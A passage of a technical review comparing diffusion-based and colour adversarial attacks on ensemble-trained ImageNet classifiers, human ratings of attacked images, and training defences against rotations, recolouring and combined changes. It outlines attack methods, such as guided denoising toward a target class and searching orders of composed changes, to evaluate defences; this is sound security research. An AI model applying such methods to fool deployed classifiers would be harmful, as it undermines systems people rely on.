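The third term preserves the picture's structure. S stands for the model's self-attention maps, which record how the parts of a picture relate to one another, and z₀ is the unaltered latent. The number of reversed steps affects the picture's appearance more. Diffusion models settle the layout in the early denoising steps and the details in the later ones, so going back only five steps leaves most of the layout alone. Chen and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which is lower when the features of two sets of images are more alike. Going back 5 steps instead of 10 lowered the FID from 97.9 to 66.7.

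No term limits how much any pixel can change. The picture stays similar because of the balance of the three weights, the small number of reversed steps and the diffusion model's tendency to produce natural images.

### DiffAttack on the three released models

Chen and colleagues computed their attacks on an undefended Inception v3, using 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. It includes an undefended ResNet-50 for comparison because the undefended Inception v3's 13.9% accuracy under DiffAttack is a white-box result.

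| Attack | ResNet-50, undefended | ens3 | ens4 | IncRes-v2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| PerC-AL | 90.8 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 88.6 |
| Momentum | 42.8 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 70.5 |
| Input diversity | 61.7 | 58.5 | 61.5 | 74.9 |
| Blurred gradients | 76.0 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 76.8 |
| Patch-wise noise | 37.9 | 45.0 | 44.6 | 62.0 |
| Frequency changes | 52.3 | 47.0 | 52.2 | 67.7 |
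| NCF | 52.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 60.5 |
| DiffAttack | 59.5 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 58.3 |

The five attacks from momentum to frequency changes are norm-bounded. DiffAttack lowered accuracy more than any of them on all three released models. Its lead over patch-wise noise was 3.7 points on IncRes-v2-ens, but only 1.2 on ens3 and 1.5 on ens4. With 1,000 images, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the two attacks were about equally strong on ens3 and ens4.

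The missing clean accuracies are a problem because the images were unusually hard for these networks. Chen and colleagues shrank them from 299 to 224 pixels square to suit Stable Diffusion, and the undefended Inception v3 classified only 80.5% correctly even without an attack. The PerC-AL row should roughly match the clean accuracy of the released models, because PerC-AL limits the change in perceived colour so tightly that it hardly transfers. It lowered the accuracy of the ten undefended networks other than the substitute by less than one point on average.

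With that row as the baseline, the momentum attack succeeded on about 53% of the images that ResNet-50 would otherwise have classified correctly, and on about 35% of those that ens3 would have. DiffAttack succeeded on 34% and 43% respectively. So ens3 was more robust than the undefended ResNet-50 against the pixel attack and less robust against the generated images. ens3 has the same architecture as the substitute, which may have made it easier to fool, but this should have helped the momentum attack too. NCF falls between the other two attacks on both networks, with 42% and 38%.

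### A comparison with the undefended Inception v3

A better comparison needs a substitute other than the defended network or its undefended counterpart. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a vision transformer, ViT-B, as the substitute and tested both the undefended Inception v3 and the released models. It also used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and reports the clean error rates.

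They compare their attack, APA, with older colour attacks and with ACA, a content-based attack from 2023 that several of the same researchers developed. ACA runs the denoising process backwards to a noisy latent, then changes that latent within a budget. Small changes to the latent can produce a very different picture. APA therefore first fine-tunes a small set of added parameters on the picture, so that the diffusion model reproduces it even from a disturbed latent. It then searches for a latent that fools the substitute model. One version of APA approximates the gradient through the denoising steps, and the other computes it in full.

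The next table gives error rates in percent. DiffPGD adds a norm-bounded pixel perturbation and then redraws the result with a diffusion model. tAdv changes texture.

| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | ens3 | ens4 | IncRes-v2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 26.9 | 25.7 | 29.6 | 20.0 |
| ColorFool | 13.9 | 17.8 | 21.3 | 10.5 |
| NCF | 25.3 | 27.4 | 31.9 | 21.8 |
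| cAdv | 27.0 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 14.6 |
| tAdv | 22.8 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 12.5 |
| DiffPGD with momentum | 40.9 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 28.1 |
| ACA | 58.8 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 53.6 |
| APA, approximate gradient | 67.6 | 66.8 | 67.4 | 63.1 |
| APA, full gradient | 74.8 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 71.4 |

Ensemble training gave no clear protection against NCF, ACA, ColorFool or the hue and saturation shift. NCF added 20.5 points to the error of the undefended Inception v3, 20.6 to that of ens3 and 23.0 to that of ens4. ACA added 54.0, 53.0 and 53.3 points for the same three models. The results for ColorFool and for the hue and saturation shift are similar, with differences of at most about three points in either direction.

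Ensemble adversarial training did help against three other attacks. cAdv added 22.2 points to the undefended network's error but only 13.1 to ens3's, tAdv added 18.0 and 10.9, and DiffPGD added 36.1 and 25.3. These attacks have something in common with pixel perturbations: DiffPGD includes one, tAdv changes texture, and cAdv makes the smallest structural changes of the colour attacks that Jiang and colleagues measured (an SSIM of 0.98, where 1 means no change). This fits the evidence from slight rotations that the released models resist little besides fine detail fitted to another network. The full-gradient version of APA is a borderline case, since it added 70.0 points to the undefended network's error and 65.7 to ens3's.

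The comparison applies only to ens3 and ens4, because Jiang and colleagues did not test an undefended Inception ResNet v2. The lower error rates of IncRes-v2-ens may come from its architecture.

Redrawing pictures with APA's fine-tuned model, without searching for a damaging latent, raised the average error rate of ten undefended networks only from 6.8% to 7.6%. Most of the errors APA causes therefore come from the attack and not from poor reconstruction. The decoder-only images in the tests of the style-space attack serve as a similar control.

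Another adversarially trained network in the same study, a newer vision transformer called ViT-B-CvSt, had a different pattern of errors. Its clean error rate was 8.4%. It misclassified 42.1% of the images from APA's full-gradient version, far fewer than the released models did. But it misclassified 35.8% of the NCF images and 38.9% of those with shifted hue and saturation, more than any released model did. Robustness to generated images and robustness to changes of colour evidently don't always go together, so results for one adversarially trained network don't reliably predict results for another.

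### Pictures generated from noise

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, go further from the original image. Their diffusion model starts from random noise and generates a picture of a requested class y. At each denoising step, the attack moves the partly finished picture towards a different class, y_tar, as judged by the substitute f:

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_{\mathrm{tar}} \mid \bar{x}_{t-1})$$

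Here x̄ is the picture the diffusion model would have produced at that step, σ_t is the noise level and s, set to 0.3, controls the strength of the attack. The final picture should look like class y to people and like y_tar to the classifier. If the attacker also supplies a reference photograph, a saliency map m, with values between 0 and 1, marks the parts that matter most for recognizing the object, and the attack blends them in at every step. Where m is 0.8, the picture takes 80% of its content from a noisy copy of the photograph and 20% from the generated picture.

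Huang and Tang tested one of the released models, IncRes-v2-ens, with 1,000 ImageNet images. The substitute seems to have been Inception v3, since the success rates they list for that network match their white-box results. The table shows success rates in percent. AdvDiff is another diffusion attack.

| Attack | ResNet-50, undefended | IncRes-v2-ens |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.3 | 19.0 |
| Input diversity | 20.0 | 12.8 |
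| Frequency changes | 24.1 | 28.0 |
| cAdv | 31.7 | 26.2 |
| NCF | 35.5 | 27.8 |
| DiffAttack | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| AdvDiff | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| ScoreAdv | 40.6 | 48.1 |

ScoreAdv fooled IncRes-v2-ens two and a half times as often as PGD did. IncRes-v2-ens did better than ResNet-50 against NCF and DiffAttack, but hardly better against PGD. This comparison doesn't match the pattern in Chen and colleagues' results. The differences between the two networks can't be attributed to ensemble training, because their architectures differ and the paper gives no clean accuracy for either.

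It is also unclear what Huang and Tang counted as a success. They describe a targeted attack, which should succeed only if the network outputs the target label, y_tar. But Chen and colleagues found that targeted versions of DiffAttack and its competitors transferred poorly, so Huang and Tang's transfer rates of 40% or more suggest that they counted any wrong label.

### Whether the picture still shows its original class

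All these rates depend on the original label still being correct, but an unrestricted edit can change what a picture shows, as when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9. This objection applies especially to ScoreAdv when it generates a picture from noise, because the only "correct" label is the one the attacker requested.

Let q be the share of attacked images that no longer show their original class, and e the network's error rate on the rest. If the network gives every lost image some other label, the measured error rate is

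$$E = q + (1 - q)\,e$$

For ens3 under ACA, E is 59.8%. The error rate e on the images that kept their class would be about 50% if a fifth of all the images had lost theirs, and about 20% if half had. If ACA had no real effect, e would equal the clean error rate of 6.8%, and about 57% of the images would need to have lost their class.

This problem affects the comparison between defended and undefended networks less than it affects the error rates. Lost images add the same q to both networks' errors, so the measured difference between the networks is the true difference multiplied by 1 − q, and its sign does not change. If half of the ACA images were lost, the one-point difference between ens3 and the undefended Inception v3 would correspond to a true difference of two points, and the finding that ensemble training did not help against ACA would still hold.

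The main results of the three attack papers include no test in which people name what the attacked images show, so q is unknown. Chen and colleagues use FID to support their claim of imperceptibility, while Jiang and colleagues use a few example images and automatic measures of similarity and quality.

### How people rated the images

Fazlija and colleagues ran the largest test of how such images look to people, with 346 participants. They studied three colour attacks (the hue and saturation shift, cAdv and NCF) and three diffusion attacks (DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP). AdvPP samples images that are close to the original and likely to fool the classifier.

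The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, and the study did not involve an ensemble-trained model. Fazlija and colleagues ran each attack on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, with full access to the model. They chose photographs that showed a single ImageNet object, had no visible editing, and were labelled correctly and confidently by the model. Participants saw only the attacked images that fooled the model.

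Each participant first passed a test for colour blindness and a check that they understood the task. They then rated 106 images one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without seeing the originals. Fifty were real photographs, fifty came from one of the attacks and six were attention checks. Participants in the studies of warped and restyled images had instead chosen the more realistic of two pictures.

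The mean ratings also give a minimum for how often people noticed a change. If a share p of the ratings is 0 or higher, the mean is at least −2(1 − p). A mean of −1.69 therefore requires at least 84% of the ratings to be negative ("probably modified" or "definitely modified"). The last column of the table gives this minimum for each attack.

| Attack | Participants | Success on the target (%) | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Rated as modified, at least (%) |
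|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 74 | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 53 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 84 |
| NCF | 61 | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 84 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 69 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 58 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 26 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if its images' mean rating was within 0.2 points of the mean for real photographs. They based this margin on how much the mean for real photographs varied between simulated groups of participants. They used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the difference is within the margin, because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test does not prove that there is none. All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even for AdvPP the gap was 1.11 points, more than five times the margin.

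The study measures visibility under conditions that favour detection. Participants knew they were looking for modified images, had as much time as they wanted and could compete on a leaderboard. Someone glancing at a photograph online would notice less. The images may also be more heavily altered than those in the transfer tests. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that attacking a robust target may require larger changes, whereas the attacks on the released models only had to fool an undefended substitute.

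The attacks that fooled the classifier most often also tended to be the easiest to notice. NCF ranks first in both respects and AdvPP ranks last. Six attacks are too few to establish a general rule, and Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success rate and imperceptibility are uncorrelated.

Automatic quality measures ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order from people. On a combined score from eight measures, NCF was best and ACA worst. One of the eight is closely related to FID, which Chen and colleagues used to support their claim that DiffAttack is imperceptible, but people rated at least 69% of DiffAttack's images as modified.

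### Which results hold up

SCOOTER answers only part of the objection about labels. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions: people still give it the original label, the classifier does not, and the image looks as unmodified as a real one. Their participants judged how modified an image looked but did not name the object, so the experiment tests the third condition but not the first. An image of a lizard with bright red patches is obviously edited, but it still shows a lizard, and a classifier that labels it as something else is wrong.

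The study therefore casts much more doubt on the claim that people don't notice these attacks than on the success rates. How much to discount the rates depends on how each attack changes the object.

The colour attacks probably keep the original class in most pictures, because objects keep their shapes. The exceptions are classes that people tell apart partly by colour, such as lemons and oranges, which ImageNet lists separately. About 22% of the pictures would need to have lost their original class to explain the whole effect of NCF on ens3, which seems unlikely. The colour attacks are therefore the best evidence that changes outside the norm ball cause real errors in ensemble-trained models, though these attacks also have the lowest success rates.

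DiffAttack's results are probably fairly reliable too. Fazlija and colleagues observed that the attack mostly changes edges in the background, sometimes leaving unrealistically smooth textures, and distorts text. These changes are easy to see but usually leave the main object recognizable.

ACA is the most doubtful case. According to Fazlija and colleagues, it produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object drawn abstractly. Its images got better ratings than DiffAttack's, but an image can look like an unedited photograph without showing the right object.

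Participants did not rate APA's images, but other classifiers' results give a rough upper limit on how many lost their original class. If a network still gives an image its original label, the image presumably still shows something of that class. ViT-B-CvSt gave the original label to 57.9% of the images from APA's full-gradient version, so at most about 42% had lost their class. ens3 misclassified 72.5% of the same images, so at least 30 percentage points of its error must come from images that ViT-B-CvSt labelled correctly, compared with a clean error rate of 6.8%. The limit could be wrong, because a classifier can get the right label from the background after the object has become unrecognizable to people.

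The same calculation for ACA leaves only about nine points, since ViT-B-CvSt misclassified 51.1% of ACA's images. Nine points is hardly more than the clean error rate of ens3, so lost labels could explain most of ACA's apparent success, although this does not show that they do. No human test or comparison of this kind is available for ScoreAdv.

AdvPP was the hardest to notice, but none of the three attack papers reports results for it on ensemble-trained models. It also fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 8.1% of the photographs.

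### Different budgets and attackers without access

The colour and diffusion attacks have no common budget. They limit different things, such as the range of a colour mapping or the distance between two latents, and DiffAttack has no fixed limit.

For example, ACA and APA both move the latent in steps of 0.04 for ten rounds, but APA may move it by up to 0.4 in total, while ACA's default limit, which Fazlija and colleagues used, is 0.1. If Jiang and colleagues ran ACA with its default settings, part of APA's advantage comes from having a limit four times as large. APA's images were still closer to the originals by the automatic measures (an LPIPS distance of 0.23 with the full gradient, compared with 0.37 for ACA), presumably because APA fine-tunes on each picture. But SCOOTER gives reason to doubt how well such measures match what people see.

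The attackers also did not adapt to the defence. In the results above, they had no access to the released models and used one undefended substitute, the setting where ensemble training should do best. Norm-bounded transfer attacks from four substitutes have fooled all three released models on more than 94% of images, compared with the 71% to 74% that APA reached from one substitute.

A colour attack can fool a model much more often when the attacker has full access to it. In SCOOTER, NCF fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 92.2% of photographs that the network had originally classified correctly and confidently. In the transfer tests of Jiang and colleagues, it produced error rates of only 22% to 32% on the released models. The ResNet-50 had a different kind of adversarial training, so its result is only indirect evidence about ensemble adversarial training. Still, the released models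 have almost no defence against white-box pixel attacks, and an attacker who could fit the colours to them directly would probably achieve much higher error rates than in the transfer tests.

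## Experiments that train against a wider range of changes

Ensemble-trained networks misclassify many warped and recoloured pictures, but their adversarial training images contained only small pixel changes. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that developers could extend their approach to several measures of change, but did not test this. Researchers have since trained networks on changes in rotation, colour and style, and on combinations of these. None of the experiments below computes its training attacks on fixed source networks, as ensemble adversarial training does, so they provide only indirect evidence about that method.

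### Training on one attack and testing with another

Xu and colleagues, who developed the style-space attack, ran a small cross-training experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained one network normally and three adversarially, using PGD, a texture attack and the style-space attack. They then tested all four with these attacks and the hue and saturation shift. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates in percent.

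| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | Texture | Style-space | Hue and saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 62.2 |
| PGD | 78.1 | 44.2 | 78.8 | 94.0 | 65.1 |
| Texture | 76.9 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 95.7 | 69.9 |
| Style-space | 82.4 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 73.3 | 48.3 |

Xu and colleagues write that PGD training cut PGD's success by 55% and the texture attack's by 22%, and that style-space training cut the style-space attack's success by 27% and the colour attack's by 13%. These figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are almost the same for three of the four rates, which started at or near 100%, but the colour attack's rate fell from 62.2% to 48.3%, a drop of 14 points and a relative reduction of 22%.

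Training against one attack also protected against others, but only similar ones. Training on textures reduced PGD's success by 37 points, slightly more than it reduced the texture attack's own success. Neither PGD training nor texture training helped against the colour attack, and the texture-trained network did worse against it than the undefended one. Jiang and colleagues' results for ens3 and ens4 are similar. Those models resisted a texture attack somewhat better than the undefended Inception v3 but had no clear advantage against shifted hue and saturation.

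Style-space training was also weak against its own attack, which succeeded 73.3% of the time. The comparison with PGD training is somewhat unfair, because Xu and colleagues trained with a PGD budget of 8 levels and tested with only 4, while the style-space attack used 2,000 optimization steps in testing and only 400 in training. Increasing the training attack from 50 steps to 200 lowered the success rate from 83.2% to 73.7%, but doubling the steps again made almost no difference. Using a deeper network with 200 training steps lowered the rate to 66.4%. Xu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and suggest that robustness to style may be inherently harder to learn.

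### The max and average objectives

Each of those networks trained on a single attack. A developer who knows several attacks in advance can train one network on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, extend the min-max objective in two ways. Suppose there are n kinds of change, where T_k(x, δ) applies change k to the image x and S_k is the set of values that δ may take, such as a range of angles. The "max" objective trains on whichever change does the most damage to each image:

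$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{k} \; \max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, T_k(x, \delta), y)\right]$$

The "average" objective trains on the worst example of every kind:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, T_k(x, \delta), y)\right]$$

If the worst pixel noise gives an image a loss of 0.3 and the worst rotation gives it 1.5, the max objective uses 1.5 and the model trains only on the rotated image, while the average objective uses 0.9 and the model trains on both. The max objective suits defense against an attacker who can choose a different kind of change for every image. Both objectives require running all n attacks on every batch, so the computation grows in proportion to n.

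Ensemble adversarial training resembles the average objective in drawing its source networks at random, but these networks all supply pixel perturbations. To extend the method as Tramèr and colleagues proposed, a developer would also have to compute rotations or recolourings on the fixed source networks.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) offers a third option for several norm balls by merging the separate attacks into a single PGD attack that uses information from all the norms.

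### Pixel noise together with rotations

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on pixel noise of up to 4 levels and on rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. They tested the rotations and shifts by exhaustive search. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column counts an image as correct only if neither attack fools the network.

| Training | Average over the two attacks | Correct under both |
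|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel noise | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| Both, average objective | 73.0 | 65.2 |
| Both, max objective | 72.4 | 65.7 |

The network trained on pixel noise kept 71.0% accuracy under pixel noise, so its accuracy under rotations and shifts must have been about 9%. Training on rotations and shifts alone gave about 83% accuracy against them and none against noise. Training on both gave most of the benefit of each. Training can therefore largely remove the weakness to rotation, though accuracy is about five points lower than the 71.0% that would have been possible if the two goals did not conflict.

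Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict is unavoidable for a simple artificial dataset. Each example has one strong feature, which almost determines the label, and many weak features, each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other. Their sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.04 against the label, the averages change sign and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

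A network that resists this noise has to rely on the strong feature, which a shift of 0.04 hardly affects. But a rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions in the picture (49 if the attacker can shift it by 3 pixels in each direction). A network that resists these moves has to ignore the strong feature and use the weak ones. For every classifier, the average error over the two attacks is at least

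$$\frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

With two equally common classes, guessing gives an error of 1/2. Real photographs have many more useful features, and the CIFAR-10 results show a much milder conflict. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such simple distributions are not evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

Training on two kinds of change doesn't fully protect against mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker divide the budget between the two kinds, for example by combining a rotation of up to 15 degrees and a shift of up to 1.5 pixels with noise of 2 levels. The max-trained network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

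Gradient masking also returned when Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on three norms (L1, L2 and L-infinity). The network learned to ignore pixel values below the L-infinity budget, which blocks small noise on every pixel but also gives dark pixels a gradient of zero. An L1 or L2 attack can still brighten a few pixels enough to pass the threshold, but the zero gradients caused gradient attacks to miss many adversarial images. Accuracy was only 52% once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients. Perturbations from fixed sources might have helped, but they computed the training attacks on the network being trained.

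### Random training on 24 transformations

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tried a method that needs less computation on a much wider range of changes. They chose 24 transformations in five groups: geometric changes, random noise, blurring, brightness and contrast, and simulated weather such as fog. For each training image, they picked one transformation at random and applied it with random settings. They call this ensemble training, although it involves only one network.

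This method does not search for damaging settings. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Sehwag and colleagues found that it made networks about as robust as training on the worst of ten random settings did, with about a sixth of the computation. Like perturbations from fixed sources, random transformations don't depend on the network being trained, so they don't encourage gradient masking.

A ResNet-50 was tested on the full ImageNet against the most damaging of 50 random settings of each transformation. Averaged over the 24 transformations, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 50.0%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 68.4% to 71.8%.

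These gains look larger partly because the baseline network had no data augmentation. An ordinary ResNet-50 is more accurate on clean images, at about 76%, and probably tolerates small shifts better. The 50.0% accuracy is also a mean over attacks, and it would be lower if the attacker could choose the worst of the 24 transformations for each image.

Sehwag and colleagues also trained separate networks on single transformations to see whether this protected against other transformations. On ImageNet, training on one transformation raised accuracy against others in the same group by 6 to 20 points. Accuracy against transformations in other groups changed by an average of −0.25 points, and training on blurring lowered accuracy against changes of brightness and contrast by 6 points. On the ten-class subset, accuracy against transformations in other groups rose by an average of 2.3 points. A developer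 who adds rotations to the training images can therefore expect some protection against shearing but almost none against fog.

Training a network on all the transformations did not protect it inside the norm ball either. Its accuracy against L-infinity perturbations of 2/255 was 0% on the ten-class subset. When Sehwag and colleagues added L-infinity perturbations to the training, accuracy against them rose to 64%, and robustness to the other changes fell by only 1% to 5%.

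### Training on combined changes

An attacker can also apply several changes to the same picture. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks against such combinations. Their attack uses six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and L-infinity noise. It works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses an order for the changes.
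2. The attacker applies the first change and adjusts its size with gradient steps, as in PGD, to raise the loss. The size must stay within a fixed range, such as 10 degrees of rotation either way.
3. The attacker applies the next change to the result and adjusts it in the same way, until all the changes are in place.
4. If the picture still doesn't fool the network, the attacker picks a better order and starts again.

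Six changes can be applied in 720 orders. To avoid trying them all, the attacker keeps a table with a weight for each change at each position in the sequence. The attacker uses gradients to raise the weights that increase the loss, then converts the table into an order.

Generalized adversarial training (GAT) uses this attack in the min-max objective. Hsiung and colleagues found training from scratch unstable, so they started from networks that already resisted L-infinity noise. The table gives accuracy in percent, and all the networks are ResNet-50s. AutoAttack tests only L-infinity noise, of up to 8 pixel levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

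| Data | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Five semantic changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| | PGD | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| | Perceptual, own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| | Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.8 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| | GAT | 82.1 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.1 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| | PGD | 62.4 | 28.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
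| | Fast single-step | 53.8 | 24.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| | GAT | 60.0 | 20.9 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Compared with PGD training, GAT raised accuracy against the five semantic changes by 45 points on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet. It lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 and 2.4 points, and accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.3 and 8.0. Compared with standard training, it lowered clean accuracy by 13.1 and 16.1 points, mostly because it started from networks that had already lost accuracy through adversarial training. GAT also required a lot of computation, taking 28 hours on 8 GPUs for CIFAR-10 and about three days on 64 GPUs for ImageNet.

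The networks trained only on pixel noise did worse against semantic changes than the undefended ones. Lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because even among images that each network had originally classified correctly, the five changes fooled the standard ImageNet network 72.9% of the time, the PGD-trained one 85.6% and the fast single-step one 93.3%. Ensemble adversarial training is also largely single-step training on pixel noise, so it might increase vulnerability to white-box semantic attacks too. The transfer tests of ens3 and ens4 showed no such effect for recoloured pictures, but no comparable white-box test of those models seems to exist.

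Searching for damaging combinations mattered more here than in the experiments of Sehwag and colleagues. Hsiung and colleagues also ran ordinary adversarial training on a training set generated with random combinations of the semantic changes. The best resulting network had 47.5% accuracy against the five changes, compared with about 67% for GAT networks of the same architecture. A likely reason is that a random combination of five changes is rarely close to the worst combination, whereas a random setting of a single change is often close to the worst setting.

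The measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack, as it does inside the norm ball. *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of this work, reported 45.5% accuracy against all six changes for a wide ResNet fine-tuned with the TRADES loss. The 2022 paper reports 5.0% for the same architecture fine-tuned with the same loss. The training may have differed in other ways, but the attack was clearly stronger, because accuracy also fell from 7.6% to 1.5% for the baseline network trained only with TRADES. The best method in the later paper therefore uses a different loss.

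All these tests use the same changes and ranges as the training, so they don't show whether GAT helps against warps, restyled pictures or generated images.

### Training within a perceptual distance

Listing changes one by one always leaves some out. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes training on any image that looks similar to the original, with similarity measured by LPIPS, which compares a network's internal activations. If φ(x) stands for the suitably scaled activations, the attacker may use any image x′ for which

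$$\left\| \phi(x') - \phi(x) \right\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

This replaces the norm ball on pixels with one on activations, to include slight warps and tints that change many pixel values a lot but hardly change how the picture looks. The activations can come from the network being trained or from a separate one, such as AlexNet, an older image classifier. The paper describes this as the first adversarial training method its authors know of that generalizes to unforeseen attacks without refusing to classify some inputs.

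Hsiung and colleagues found much less favourable results. Both perceptually trained networks did worse against the five semantic changes than the PGD-trained network, and much worse than the undefended one. This may be partly because of the size of the changes, since the hue attack can shift hues by any amount, which could take an image well outside a small perceptual ball. But the perceptually trained networks also did worse than the undefended one against rotations of at most 10 degrees, with accuracies of 74.1% and 63.8% compared with 88.1%. Most of that gap comes from their lower clean accuracy. Rotation fooled them on 11.8% and 13.0% of the images they had originally classified correctly, compared with 8.0% for the undefended network.

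The perceptual ball also inherits the weaknesses of the network that measures the distance. It includes changes that people would notice if they barely affect that network's activations, and excludes harmless changes that affect the activations strongly.

### Attacks that the developer did not foresee

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests ImageNet networks on changes absent from their training. It includes four new attacks, which use JPEG distortion, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. They found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that the usual L-infinity tests measured only a narrow part of robustness.

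A later benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tested 16 models with 9 attacks at 20 strengths each. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, worst-case accuracy over these attacks was below that of random guessing. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on a dataset with ten equally common classes, and an attacker who can choose among many attacks at high strengths can push a network's accuracy below that.

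*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still describes semantic attacks as under-explored compared with norm-bounded ones, and notes that evaluations often use only one type of attack. It assembles a suite of 21 attacks, including one perceptual attack and three norm-based attacks.

Other researchers no longer expect one round of training to cover every attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) separates attacks known beforehand from those that appear later, and proposes adapting the network whenever a new kind appears. This is a realistic response, because training against one kind of change protects poorly against very different kinds, but it leaves the network exposed until someone notices the new attack and updates it to resist that attack. The generalization bound of Tramèr and colleagues offers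 no assurance in the meantime, because it gives no useful limit for attacks that differ greatly from those used in training.

Purification, an alternative to adversarial training, uses a model to reconstruct each image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarial training, including the perceptual kind, protects only against the attacks used in training, while purification generalizes well to unseen ones. Its authors have an interest in this conclusion because they propose a purification method. They also report that adversarial training generalized better than purification across different attacks within the same norm ball.

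In these studies, an "unseen" attack may still be a norm-bounded change to pixels. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tunes its purification method on L-infinity attacks and then tests it on unseen L1 and L2 attacks, reaching 65.11% and 73.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Good results on another norm are weak evidence of robustness to recoloured or redrawn pictures. A purifier can remove noise because natural images rarely contain it, but it is less likely to undo a change of hue that leaves the picture looking natural.

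### Voting networks trained for diversity

Some defences use an ensemble of networks that vote on each image. The developer can train the networks jointly and penalise them for having similar gradients or making similar mistakes, so that a perturbation that fools one network is less likely to fool the others.

There seems to be no published test of diversity-trained ensembles on warped, recoloured or generated images. The networks in these ensembles are usually trained to respond differently to small pixel changes, but they can still share a weakness to rotation if none of them trained on rotated images. In Wan and colleagues' experiment with transposed images, all seven networks lost 42 to 48 points of accuracy despite their different architectures and training. A vote among them would help only to the extent that they failed on different images.

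A developer could instead combine specialists, such as one network that resists noise and another that resists rotation. But Tramèr and Boneh warn that such an ensemble may resist neither. Suppose the ensemble averages the two networks' class probabilities, and an attacker adds noise to a picture of a cat. The noise-resistant network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while the other gives "cat" 1% and "dog" 99%. The averages are 30.5% for "cat" and 69.5% for "dog", so the ensemble labels the cat a dog. Sehwag and colleagues found that each specialist was still vulnerable to transformations it hadn't been trained on, so they trained a single network on all the transformations.

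A rule for choosing between specialists can work better than averaging them. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the rotations in their CIFAR-10 test leave black areas at the edges. An ensemble could send pictures with black edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the noise specialist. This would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, but it would fail if an attacker rotated a picture without leaving black edges, or added noise to a rotated one.

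### Certifying a range of changes

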